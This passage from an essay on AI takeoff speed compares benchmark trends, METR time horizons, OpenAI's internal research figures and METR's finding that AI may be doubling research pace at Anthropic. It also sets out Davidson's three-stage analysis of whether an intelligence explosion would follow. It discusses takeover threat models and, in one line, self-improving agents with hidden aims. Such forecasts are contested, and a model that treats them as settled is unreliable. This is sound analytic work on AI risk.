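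A single straight line fit the first three measures poorly. Two lines fit best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering and which companies began releasing in 2024. Reasoning models made a one-off jump in performance, then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. This is the clearest discontinuity in the recent record, but it was modest and not confined to one company. Epoch got much the same result when it looked only at the main models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

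On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. Epoch suggests this is because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions companies haven't trained them for. There was also only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The same few years therefore contain a jump, a faster trend or a smooth trend, depending on the test. Several accelerating curves fitted the first three measures almost as well as the two lines did, so nobody can tell from this data whether AI has moved to a new steady rate or is still speeding up.

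Epoch's three fast measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics problems, where a computer can check the answer. Companies can therefore train a model on them by reinforcement learning, automatically rewarding each correct solution. Good judgement about, say, which research project to start is harder to reward. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes METR's tests of some tasks that are hard to reward in this way. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of claims about superintelligence, said this didn't surprise him and called for much more work on open-ended tasks.

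### Inside the companies

OpenAI's figures on its own research staff reflect real work more closely than any benchmark does. In November 2026 it reported that its agents had completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The success rate ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. Doubling the overall rate in seven months is fast, but two data points are too few to show whether it jumped or rose steadily.

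These agents do much worse than METR's horizons suggest. If they manage slightly under half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours, their horizon on real research is perhaps a tenth of METR's 27 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares the figures at a stricter standard, 80 percent success. An extrapolation of METR's trend gives 26.7 hours for the best models in September. Naam finds that this is 133 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times as long as Google's, which makes the internal figures about twelve and nine minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted.

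Some of the gap may arise because researchers give their agents tasks that nobody could complete, which a benchmark leaves out. Anthropic, which has published less, may also be ahead of both companies. But a gap of more than a hundredfold is too large to dismiss, and it is evidence for a slower takeoff in calendar time. It isn't evidence for smooth progress over jumps, because a system that fails at messy tasks today could still improve at them suddenly.

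### The output test

Christiano's own test, a four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling, remains undecided, because world output has come nowhere near either.

A slow takeoff could still begin from today's ordinary growth. Output would double within four years if it grew by 3, 10, 30 and 36 percent in successive years. But the test gets harder to pass if AI keeps improving tenfold a year and output doesn't respond. Christiano suggested in 2022 that Yudkowsky should win a bet if growth reached 50 percent in one year after less than 10 percent the year before, or if it became clear that runaway progress in AI research would come before the economy had time to grow. So far AI's abilities have changed far more than total output has. Yudkowsky predicted this, arguing that regulation and slow adoption would hold output back, but Christiano also expected modest growth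 at this stage, so it isn't yet much evidence for either view over the other.

### AI that improves AI

People did nearly all the work behind the progress in these records. Foom was always a claim about what happens once AI takes over that work, so a smooth record up to now can't refute it. But the record does bear on Christiano's prediction that AI would be mediocre at improving AI before it was great at it, since the mediocre kind has arrived.

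The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Newsroom America's summary, it found that AI may be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. METR's staff saw internal data but warned that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way. If the finding is right, there is a stage at which AI does a large share of the research and people still do the rest. Alexander argued in 2022 that such a stage must exist, because in some laboratories interns do most of the work but still need a brilliant professor for the hardest problems.

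In 2022, Christiano predicted that by the time AI doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year in other fields, and most likely about a trillion. METR's finding makes it possible to check this prediction now. A much smaller figure would suggest that AI had become good at research well before it became good at everything else, which is closer to what Yudkowsky feared.

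To assess whether the loop will run away, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, split it into three stages. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson thought METR's report showed that the first stage was much stronger than he had believed. He changed his mind only slightly about the second, because researchers also need computing power to run experiments, and a shortage of it could still slow progress later. The third seemed a little stronger than before. He saw strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow.

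The record so far can't settle the question, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose AI software becomes twice as good in six months, with no new chips. Each later doubling might then take 20 percent less time than the last, or 20 percent more.

| Doublings | Months, if each takes 20% less time | Months, if each takes 20% more time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 11 | 13 |
| 5 | 20 | 45 |
| 10 | 27 | 156 |
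| 20 | 30 | 1,120 |

In the first case AI becomes about a million times better in two and a half years, and in the second that takes more than ninety years. Neither path has a jump. The two paths complete their second doubling only two or three months apart, which is well within the uncertainty of any current measurement. So people could watch continuous progress for a year and still not know which path they were on.

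Yudkowsky has never claimed to know exactly where the steep part begins. In 2021 he said he was confident about AI well above von Neumann's level, and less sure the further AI was below it. He also said deep learning had become general sooner than the picture he defended against Hanson implied, so reality might turn out more extreme than the part he was sure of. Hanson restated his position in 2023, and *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as expecting a transition of roughly a decade, sometime in the next few centuries, after which the economy might double every few months. A transition of that length would very probably count as slow in Christiano's sense. Hanson also thought chatbots were especially unlike the self-improving agents with hidden aims that people feared.

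If the loop does speed up, continuity won't guarantee that many projects stay competitive. A commenter in the 2019 LessWrong thread pointed out that companies build their best systems only every couple of months, so if progress is fast enough, each new system could be far better than the last. Gaps between rivals would widen too. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a company two months ahead has AI about one and a half times as good as its competitor's. If the doubling time fell to two weeks, the same lead would make it about twenty times as good.

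Hanson argued that a lead in AI wouldn't stay in one place, because discoveries leak and firms trade. He was right for most of the deep learning era. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A company has little reason to withhold such information unless it thinks it knows something its rivals don't.
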